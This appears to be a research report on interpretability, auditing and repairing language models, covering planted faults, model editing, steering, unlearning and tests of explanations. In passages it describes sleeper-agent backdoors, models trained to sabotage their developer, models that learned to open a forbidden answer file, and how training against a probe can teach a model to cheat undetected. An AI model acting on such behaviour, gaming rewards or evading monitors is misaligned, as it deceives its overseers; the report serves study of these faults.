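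Goodfire tested amplification on a small Llama model after training it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 attempts without amplification and once in 30 with it. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary attempts, or 89 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Amplification also raised the rate of a sleeper agent's hidden phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, without anyone entering the trigger.

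The sleeper-agent result is better evidence that the method can find unknown faults, because Goodfire used random prompts. The marriage question came from earlier research on emergent misalignment, so the researchers already knew it was a good question to test. The method also exaggerates how common a fault is. In a third experiment, the model amplified after 5% of a training run complied with a harmful request once in 25 attempts, while the finished model complied once in 100. The scores are outputs, so the method is a behavioural test that requires more access than ordinary users have.

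Comparing models' internals may not work better than this sort of test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares ways of describing how two models differ and finds that a baseline built on an ordinary language model does about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

A weakness of all these games is that planting a fault may leave traces that a natural fault would not. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that training a model on one narrow topic changes its activations in ways that reveal the topic, even on unrelated web text. If every training example is about cakes, nothing in training discourages a general shift towards cakes. Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces, which suggests that they come partly from the narrowness of the training.

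Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether internal tools can find a planted habit. They planted three harmless habits in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each habit, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. The internal tools' success still varied widely. With activation oracles, investigators identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

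One of the methods, meant to be more realistic, trained the habit into the model during the ordinary final stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Investigators using activation oracles succeeded only 10.8% of the time on models trained this way. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy of the original. A developer usually has earlier versions, but comparing against one of those also picks up everything else the model has learned since.

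The objection applies to some tools more than others, because clumsy training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some published model organisms had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. One, trained to answer only yes or no about buying a car, could no longer give any reason for its answer, so an investigator learned little by asking. Among 19 other models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Planted faults are therefore an unreliable substitute for natural ones, since they may be either easier or harder to find.

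The argument for planting faults is that the right answer is known. If an investigator finds nothing in an ordinary model, there may have been nothing to find, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a partial way around this in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system collects odd behaviour from ordinary models and tests changes to the prompt to find out what affects it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that picks a random number between limits. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, which made the error only once in 30 attempts after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

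Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus predicted no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, although similar tools had helped in auditing games. The researchers think the tools helped in those games because a planted secret shows up as something out of place, such as a hidden word that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural error is usually in the prompt already. The tools' outputs mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

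This result counts seriously against the tools, but it doesn't directly measure whether they find unknown faults. Opus received the symptom and a possible cause, so it only had to judge a hypothesis. It also could not steer the model or patch its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Internal tools might still help people think of hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using natural language autoencoders. But Karvonen and colleagues checked four published examples, including the model that replied to English prompts in another language, and Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone.

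### How many faults would an audit miss?

On AuditBench, an investigator with the best tool misses 42% of planted faults, and one with chat alone misses 64.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average miss rate across all the tools is 77.8%. The scoring is lenient in one way, because it counts a fault as found if one of the investigator's ten guesses is right. In practice, someone would have to test all ten guesses, and on a model with no fault all ten would be wrong. AuditBench has no such models, so it can't measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm.

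The figures may be harsh in another way, since some of the planted faults may barely exist. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The study's own auditing method worked on all seven, but these were by design the models with the clearest faults. (The success rates above come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model.)

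Audits do better when the fault is serious and the model makes no effort to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave five models to a person working with an automated agent. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and the audit identified all three without flagging the two benign models. Five models are too few to establish a rate. An audit that catches 60% of saboteurs would catch all three about a fifth of the time. The result is also weak evidence about models that conceal their aims.

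The more faults an audit can find, the more a clean result should reassure a developer. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.5%. If it finds only 22.2%, as on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%.

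## Does finding the cause make a reliable repair possible?

The natural way to repair a fault found by an audit is to find the part of the network that causes it and change that part. In 2022, researchers tried this on individual facts, and it seemed to work very well. A year later, another group found that knowing the apparent location of a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

### Changing a fact from somewhere else

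In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model answers "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely, and then restored activations from the undisturbed run. Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name recovered much of the lost probability. They concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject.

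Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites a fact by changing the second table, W2, of one such MLP. Let k be the list of neuron values that the subject's name produces, and v the output that would lead the model to the new answer. Leaving out a correction for common inputs, the edit is

W2′ = W2 + (v − W2 · k) kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying W2′ by k then gives exactly v. The edited models usually gave the new answer to reworded prompts too, and mostly left facts about other subjects alone.

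In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact with causal tracing helps with editing it. They measured how strongly tracing pointed to each layer for a given fact, and how well an edit at that layer worked. The two had almost no correlation, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. For one of the other kinds of edit they tried, the tracing results had some predictive value, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

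Both findings can be true because tracing shows which activations carry the information behind the model's existing answer, whereas an edit succeeds if a new answer scores highest. Suppose a middle layer adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An editor can leave that layer alone and make another one add 5 to the score for "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. "Paris" then outscores "Seattle", even though the middle layer still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". The network for |x − y| could also be repaired somewhere other than the fault, since doubling h2's incoming weights made up for a fault in its outgoing weight.

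The best place to repair a failure may not be where its cause is, so a successful repair doesn't confirm that the cause has been found. This is clearest when the repair replaces an answer, because many different changes can do that. Removing a fact altogether is harder because the editor has to deal with every path that leads to it, and Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that models recall facts through several paths.

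### What else an edit changes

The formula for ROME also shows how an edit can damage other facts. If another subject produces the neuron values q, the MLP's output for that subject changes by

(v − W2 · k) × (k · q) / (k · k)

If k is (2, 1) and q is (−1, 2), then k · q is 0 and the output doesn't change. If q is (1, 0) instead, then k · q is 2 and k · k is 5, so the output moves by 2/5, or 40%, of the full edit. ROME's correction for common inputs reduces this spillover but doesn't eliminate it.

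Small spillovers add up over many edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts the same unrelated fact by 1% of a full edit. Together, the shifts amount to about a third of a full edit if they point in random directions (√1000 × 1% = 32%), or ten full edits if they all point the same way.

In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that models given one edit after another first forgot things gradually and then broke down abruptly. A later paper, *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the abrupt breakdowns to a detail of how ROME's code computed k, and a corrected version avoided them. AlphaEdit, another method from 2024, restricts each edit to changes that have almost no effect on a large sample of existing knowledge. In the formula above, this means making the change zero for as many values of q as possible. This can only protect knowledge that resembles the sample.

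An edit can also fail to change things it should. If someone edits a model to believe that a person has a new brother, the model's answers about that person's siblings and parents should change as well. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the edits.

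In 2025, *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues, cast doubt on the basic success rates too. Edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in ordinary question answering, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The earlier rates were higher mainly because those tests gave the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest. The methods also failed badly with 1,000 successive edits. ROME still shows that researchers can change a chosen fact by hand, but it isn't a dependable way to maintain a model's knowledge.

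### Pushing the activations

Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights alone:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the stream at some layer, v is the direction, and α sets the strength. Researchers often find v by recording activations from texts that show a behaviour and from similar texts that don't, then subtracting the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). Researchers can also use a probe's weights or a sparse autoencoder's direction, or train v directly until it produces the behaviour they want.

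As α grows, the behaviour usually gets stronger for a while, and then the text loses its connection to the question and finally breaks down into repetition. One reason is the rescaling step in each layer, which shrinks the whole stream to a standard length. Suppose h has a length of 10 and v has a length of 1 at right angles to it. After rescaling to a length of 1, the original content and the push have these lengths:

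| α | Original content | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

At α = 50, later layers receive little except v.

The same α can also do too much on one input and too little on another. If a bad answer leads a good one by 1 point on one prompt and by 10 on another, a push worth 4 points repairs only the first. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that effects varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours many inputs moved the wrong way. An average can hide those inputs, because if 70% of inputs improve by 2 points and 30% get worse by 1, the average is still a gain of 1.1. Part of the variation they found came from superficial biases that the vectors had picked up from the training examples, such as favouring one answer letter. Some vectors also stopped working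 after reasonable changes to the prompt.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested several related interventions on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The result of testing a vector on one model is therefore weak evidence about another model, even if the same method is used to find the vector.

These results are more worrying because changing α can change which behaviour v produces, not just how much of it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each work for their own task but, when added together, steer the model towards an unrelated third one. An engineer therefore can't assume that doubling α will produce more of the same behaviour, or that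 two repairs that work separately will work together. Hewitt looked for these vectors on purpose, however, so they don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way.

### Predicting the effect at the strength in use

If direction and strength can't be separated, the measured effect of a tiny push may poorly predict the effect of a large one. Suppose a push of size α changes a behaviour's score by 2α − 0.2α². An engineer who tries a very small push finds a slope of 2 and predicts a change of 2α, which is too high by 0.2α².

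| α | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |

The small test was accurate, but steering at α = 10 had no effect. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) argues that anyone acting on a measurement should check it on new interventions at the strength they plan to use.

The name comes from tomography, which reconstructs something hidden from many partial measurements. Suppose an investigator changes attention heads 2 and 5 together. The simplest prediction is a weighted sum of their separate effects, a₂x₂ + a₅x₅, where each a is the size of the change and each x is the unknown effect per unit. One experiment can't separate the two effects, but several experiments with different combinations can. In general, the measured responses are

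y = Ax + w

where A lists the changes made in each experiment, x lists the unknown effects, and w is whatever the sum fails to predict. Large pushes increase w because the network's response bends, as in the table above. Very small ones can increase it too, because the investigator divides the response by the size of the push, and this magnifies any error that doesn't shrink with the push.

Prediction errors sometimes have a simple fix. In one of Erramilli's tests at a larger intervention strength, estimates based on tiny changes explained 81.8% of the variation in the effects of new interventions, and multiplying them all by one correction factor raised this to 96.0%. A simple sum over individual components, with a similar correction, also predicted refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B very well, and adding terms for pairs of components brought no detectable improvement. But for the task in which GPT-2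 Small completes a sentence with "Mary", the predictions needed a term for the interaction between the heads that copy the name and other heads that work against them. An investigator could distinguish these cases only by checking the prediction errors on new interventions.

Steering may move something besides its target, so a correct prediction about the target isn't enough. In a simulation, Erramilli used a model that tracked two hidden states and tried to control one of them. The controlled state could get closer to the intended value while the other moved more than before. An engineer who measured only the controlled state would have counted this as a success. The same misjudgment could occur if steering made a model less sycophantic but also less likely to admit its mistakes.

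This standard is reasonable, and most demonstrations of steering don't meet it. But the investigator still has to choose which components to change and which unwanted effects to measure, and a prediction that holds on the tested prompts may fail on others.

### Does steering do better than asking?

A developer who wants a model to behave differently can also just tell it to. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in a chosen concept. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer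 that includes the concept but is unreadable gets no credit.

In AxBench's steering tests, prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. AxBench also tested methods for detecting a concept in the activations. The simple difference between averages was among the best of these, so a direction that detects a concept well can be much less effective at producing it.

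The comparison favours prompting because models are trained extensively to follow requests. But when a developer instructs a model to suppress a behaviour, a user may write a prompt that overrides the instruction. In later work on an improved steering method, Wu and colleagues found that steering withstood some of these attacks that defeated prompting. Steering may therefore be worth the extra effort when users are likely to try to override an instruction. For ordinary changes of style or subject, there is little reason to intervene inside the model.

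Steering with a model's own neurons at least requires no training. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The lists of numbers that these neurons add to the stream steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Training a probe is therefore still the better choice for an engineer with good labels, but neurons could be useful in the first hours after someone notices a failure, before there are any labels.

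Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and suggested that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had. This fits the earlier finding that narrow training strengthened an existing toxic persona. But researchers had again planted the faults, and the auditor needed a copy of the original model.

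### Steering while the model learns

Steering can also prevent a fault from developing. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Their system takes a written description of a trait and generates opposing instructions, such as to be evil and to be helpful. It collects the model's answers under both and uses the difference between the average activations as the vector for that trait. Shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning closely matched how strongly the models later showed the trait. The vectors could also help flag problematic training data before fine-tuning.

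The researchers compared two ways of using the vectors as a repair. The first was to subtract the vector whenever the finished model ran. This reduced the trait but, at higher strengths, also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The second was to add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Although this pushed the model towards a trait such as evil during training, it limited the trait in the finished model and preserved more of the model's ability than subtraction did.

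To see why this works, suppose the training examples reward a model for showing 1 unit of a trait. Normally, training raises the model's own contribution from 0 to 1. If the researchers supply that unit by adding the vector, the error is already zero, so training doesn't change the weights. When they remove the vector, the trait goes back to 0. If they supply 1.5 units instead, training pushes the model's own contribution to −0.5, so the vector's strength also matters here. If the vector contains something useful, such as confidence in giving correct answers, the model may fail to learn that too.

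Goodfire has tried using internal signals as part of the reward. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved mathematics puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, so the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise this during training, and reports that the technique sharply reduces cheating. In early tests, it could also make models less sycophantic. So far, Goodfire has tried it only on models about 300 times smaller than the leading ones.

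Training against a probe penalizes a model when the probe detects cheating. The model can lower the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the repair has failed and the probe no longer reveals the cheating, so the developer needs another detector that wasn't used in training. Adding a persona vector carries less of this risk because it doesn't reward the model for a low reading.

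### Unlearning that hides knowledge

A repair can pass its tests and still leave the fault in place. Developers use "unlearning" to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge without losing its other abilities. Most unlearning methods train the model further, and a developer can apply them without knowing how the model stores the knowledge. Developers usually count the repair as a success if the model scores poorly on questions about the dangerous subject and as well as before on everything else.

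Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had been made to unlearn material about cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that accuracy on a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions had fallen towards chance, while general performance held up. The unlearning had worked by these measures, but on another measure, 14 of the 23 models still favoured the correct answer on most of the questions the original models had got right. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

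This case is a better argument for looking inside a model than most of the repairs above. The training that caused the apparent forgetting could be done without understanding the network, and the standard test could not distinguish forgetting from a disrupted answer. Studying the neurons helped to explain what the training had done instead of making the model forget. However, scoring the answers differently was enough to show that something was wrong, so an investigator might have found the problem without examining the neurons.

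The result doesn't show how dangerous the models are. Infobae points out that the study did not measure whether they could help someone carry out an attack, and that it covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. The standard tests may also reward the wrong methods. Dangerous knowledge may be so closely connected to harmless knowledge that a method which really removed it would damage other answers and score worse. The researchers suggest separating the dangerous material when the model is first trained, so that nobody would have to find every copy of it later.

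### One fault with several repairs

Retraining can repair a model without any understanding of its internals, as it did when the few hundred harmless examples corrected the toxic persona. Debugging utility, as Barez and colleagues use the term, requires comparing this kind of retraining with a repair based on a diagnosis. A recent series of studies on one small fault comes close to making that comparison.

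Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, often fails at mathematics because it repeats itself until it reaches the length limit for its answer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes how Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave this problem to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model. Astra was allowed 50 runs of the small model and traced the looping to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It then subtracted that direction from the outputs of 64 neurons in each of those layers, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

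The diagnosis appears to have led to a precise repair. Separate tests also found an improvement, but its size varied widely. *Self-WSP* (2026) measured 49.5% for GPT-6's best edit, against 7.0% for the original model. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) tested the public version of the edited model under different conditions and found a much smaller improvement. It also tested an edit of similar size produced by ordinary gradient descent. The table gives the scores on MATH-500. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

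| Setting | Original model | Astra's edit | Gradient-descent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, up to 4,000 tokens | 14.8% and 16.0% | 18.6% and 19.2% | 44.2% and 46.8% |
| Thinking, up to 8,000 tokens | 15.6% | 24.0% | 48.0% |
| Thinking switched off | 41.0% | 37.2% | 40.4% |

These tests used no presence penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing words. Such settings can greatly affect repetition, and they may explain the smaller gain. An engineer relying on the edit would have to test it under the settings their users will have. Erramilli wants steering tested at the strength at which it will be used for the same reason.

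In the last row, turning thinking off raised the original model's score to 41.0% without changing its weights. Neither edit improved on that score with thinking off, and Astra's scored lower, though the difference could be chance. With thinking on, the gradient-descent edit scored a few points above 41.0%. Anyone who only needed better answers to these problems could have got most of the benefit by changing one setting.

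The two edits also change different layers. Astra changed two layers in the middle of the network, and the amount its edit adds to the stream depends on the input. The edits in *A Bias in Disguise* change the first three layers. A four-column version, trained in nine minutes on one graphics processor, adds nearly the same list of numbers every time. If two such different edits can stop the loops, the success of one doesn't show that it acted on their cause. Hase and colleagues found the same problem when they edited facts.

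*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Salloum and Ali also did better than Astra's repair, using fewer runs and an optimisation method without a language model. But they designed their method from the published logs of Astra's work, so it may have benefited from what Astra found. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Some search was possible in 50 runs.

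The small model's edits to its own weights in *Self-WSP* illustrate that warning. Changing just 16 numbers, which control how quickly part of the first layer forgets earlier text, raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.0% to 24.2%. Another edit raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8% to 61.0%. For this edit, the model reused an average it had just read from its weights, but it claimed that the edit undid a scaling by that number.

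## How can a true explanation be told from a convincing false one?

A repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so the explanation has to be tested separately. False explanations can pass the obvious test, which is whether they reproduce the network's behaviour, and some also pass the stricter tests that researchers apply to a network's internals.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One method is "OR but not AND", which checks that at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another method runs two one-sided tests, "x but not y" and "y but not x", and outputs 1 if either succeeds. Here is a small network for each:

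Network A: h1 = ReLU(x + y), h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h1 − 2·h2

Network B: h1 = ReLU(x − y), h2 = ReLU(y − x), output = h1 + h2

In network A, h1 is positive if at least one input is 1, and h2 is positive only if both are. Network B is the |x − y| network from the start of this report.

| x, y | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
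| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same outputs for all four inputs, so these outputs can't show which method a network uses. The method matters for repairs. If the answer for (1, 1) were wrong, an engineer should check h2, the neuron that detects this case in network A, but network B has no such neuron.

We can tell which method each of these networks uses by looking at its activations. Network B produces the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so nothing in this layer can represent OR, which has different values for those inputs. Network A produces the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so nothing in its layer can represent "x but not y", which has different values for those two. But a wider layer may give all four inputs different activations, and then both methods may seem to fit the same network.

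### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search extensively for explanations that meet the field's usual criteria.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network without the rest of the neurons and connections, and 85 still got every answer right. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

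Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for its variables. To check a match, they used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose the algorithm is "OR but not AND" and the network is processing (1, 0). They replace the activations that supposedly represent AND with those from a run on (1, 1). OR and AND are now both 1, so the network should output 0. They tried two algorithms, and each had matches that correctly predicted the result of every such intervention, 159 in total.

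Méloux and colleagues consider most of these explanations incompatible, but they define incompatibility broadly, so two explanations conflict even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so networks trained on many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

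Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But explanations that agree on every tested case may still imply different repairs, as the two accounts of XOR do, and an engineer then has to choose between them.

### Why a flexible enough match proves nothing

The search for an algorithm inside a network relies on causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on either have matching effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that performs a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task.

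The proof also makes some other assumptions, which they consider reasonable. The inputs must be something that can be listed one by one, as texts can. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

To see why the result holds, suppose that all four XOR inputs have different activations. A map can then be a look-up table that lists the values of OR and AND for each pattern of activations. Another table can list "x but not y" and "y but not x" for the same patterns. Interventions don't rule out either table. If an algorithm predicts an output of 0 after a change, its table can translate the changed variables into some activations that make the network output 0. Both tables match perfectly, but only because someone wrote the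 algorithm into them. (Networks A and B escape this argument because each gives two different inputs the same activations.)

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on models with 31 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete a sentence such as the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a complex enough map, the predictions about interchange interventions were 100% correct, even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

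Allowing only linear maps therefore avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for how complex a map should be, but they did find one useful warning sign, which was the map's low accuracy on test sentences containing names absent from its training data.

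### A patch can open a path the network doesn't use

Simple linear directions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network with three neurons that copies its input x to the output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third carries the signal. If an investigator runs the network on 1 and patches in h3 from a run on 5, the output changes from 1 to 5, as expected.

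Suppose the investigator instead patches only along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between h1 and h2. The activations of the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the original activations, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The difference between the runs comes from h1, which never affects the output, while the patch's effect comes from h2, which never varies in normal use. Patching either neuron alone would have changed nothing, yet patching this direction has the effect we would expect if it carried the input.

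Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. An automatic search found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names Mary and John. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name, and removing the corresponding part lowered the reduction only to 127.5%.

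Opening an unused path like this may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and object that the removal test can reject a correct explanation. In the three-neuron network, for example, h3 clearly carries the signal, but part of its direction has no effect on the output either. When they removed this part and patched along the rest, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5.

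The 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one. On that scale, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which looks better than h3. Rescaling the remaining direction to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives 5 for both directions. Either way, the test can't pick out h3, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after the removal. The test can be more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP writes 768 numbers to the stream.

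Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer, because three components that each shifted the preference by half would together reverse it.

For diagnosis, the result of patching the whole MLP layer matters more than the choice of word. If patching it doesn't weaken the model's preference, the layer probably doesn't supply the information about order in normal use. The layer could contain two signals that cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues doubt this because their argument implies that such pairs would exist in a great many layers.

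### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many small volumes of the scan without correcting for the number of tests, found activity that seemed related to the task. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by accident, about 500 will pass. Dividing the 5% threshold by 10,000 would reduce the expected number of false positives to 0.05.

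*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI, running the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism. The easiest choice is a network with random weights. Several popular methods return plausible explanations for such networks.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature from example texts, then used only that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. For the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate on the random networks as on the trained ones.

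A random network still turns the word "Paris" into roughly the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris", and the description will be correct. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the descriptions' accuracy fell nearly to chance. The descriptions therefore depend on regularities in the text that even a random network preserves.

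Another measure did separate the two kinds of network. The researchers calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models, features generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

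Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models.

Probes have the same weakness. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. It compared the results with those from 100 randomised copies, using the formula

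p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all random networks)

If 3 of the 100 random networks matched the trained one, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. The probes easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better there than on the random networks at any layer. A probe that identified parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on random networks, but only in the middle layers.

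A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because reviews contain words such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and the network preserves enough information about those words for the probe to use. The probe's success on BERT is therefore not good evidence that BERT's layers computed the sentiment, though the trained model may still represent it.

### What each safeguard catches

An untrained network is a good control for methods that produce an explanation whatever the weights are. This control can take little compute, because 20 random networks are enough for the formula above to give a p as low as 1/21, or 0.048, and researchers can randomise part of an existing model without training a new one. The choice of which weights to randomise affects what is tested. For example, keeping the trained word representations and randomising only the later layers tests what those layers add. But researchers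 can't use this control to decide between two explanations that both depend on training. A trained XOR network, for instance, may score higher than random ones under either account of how it works.

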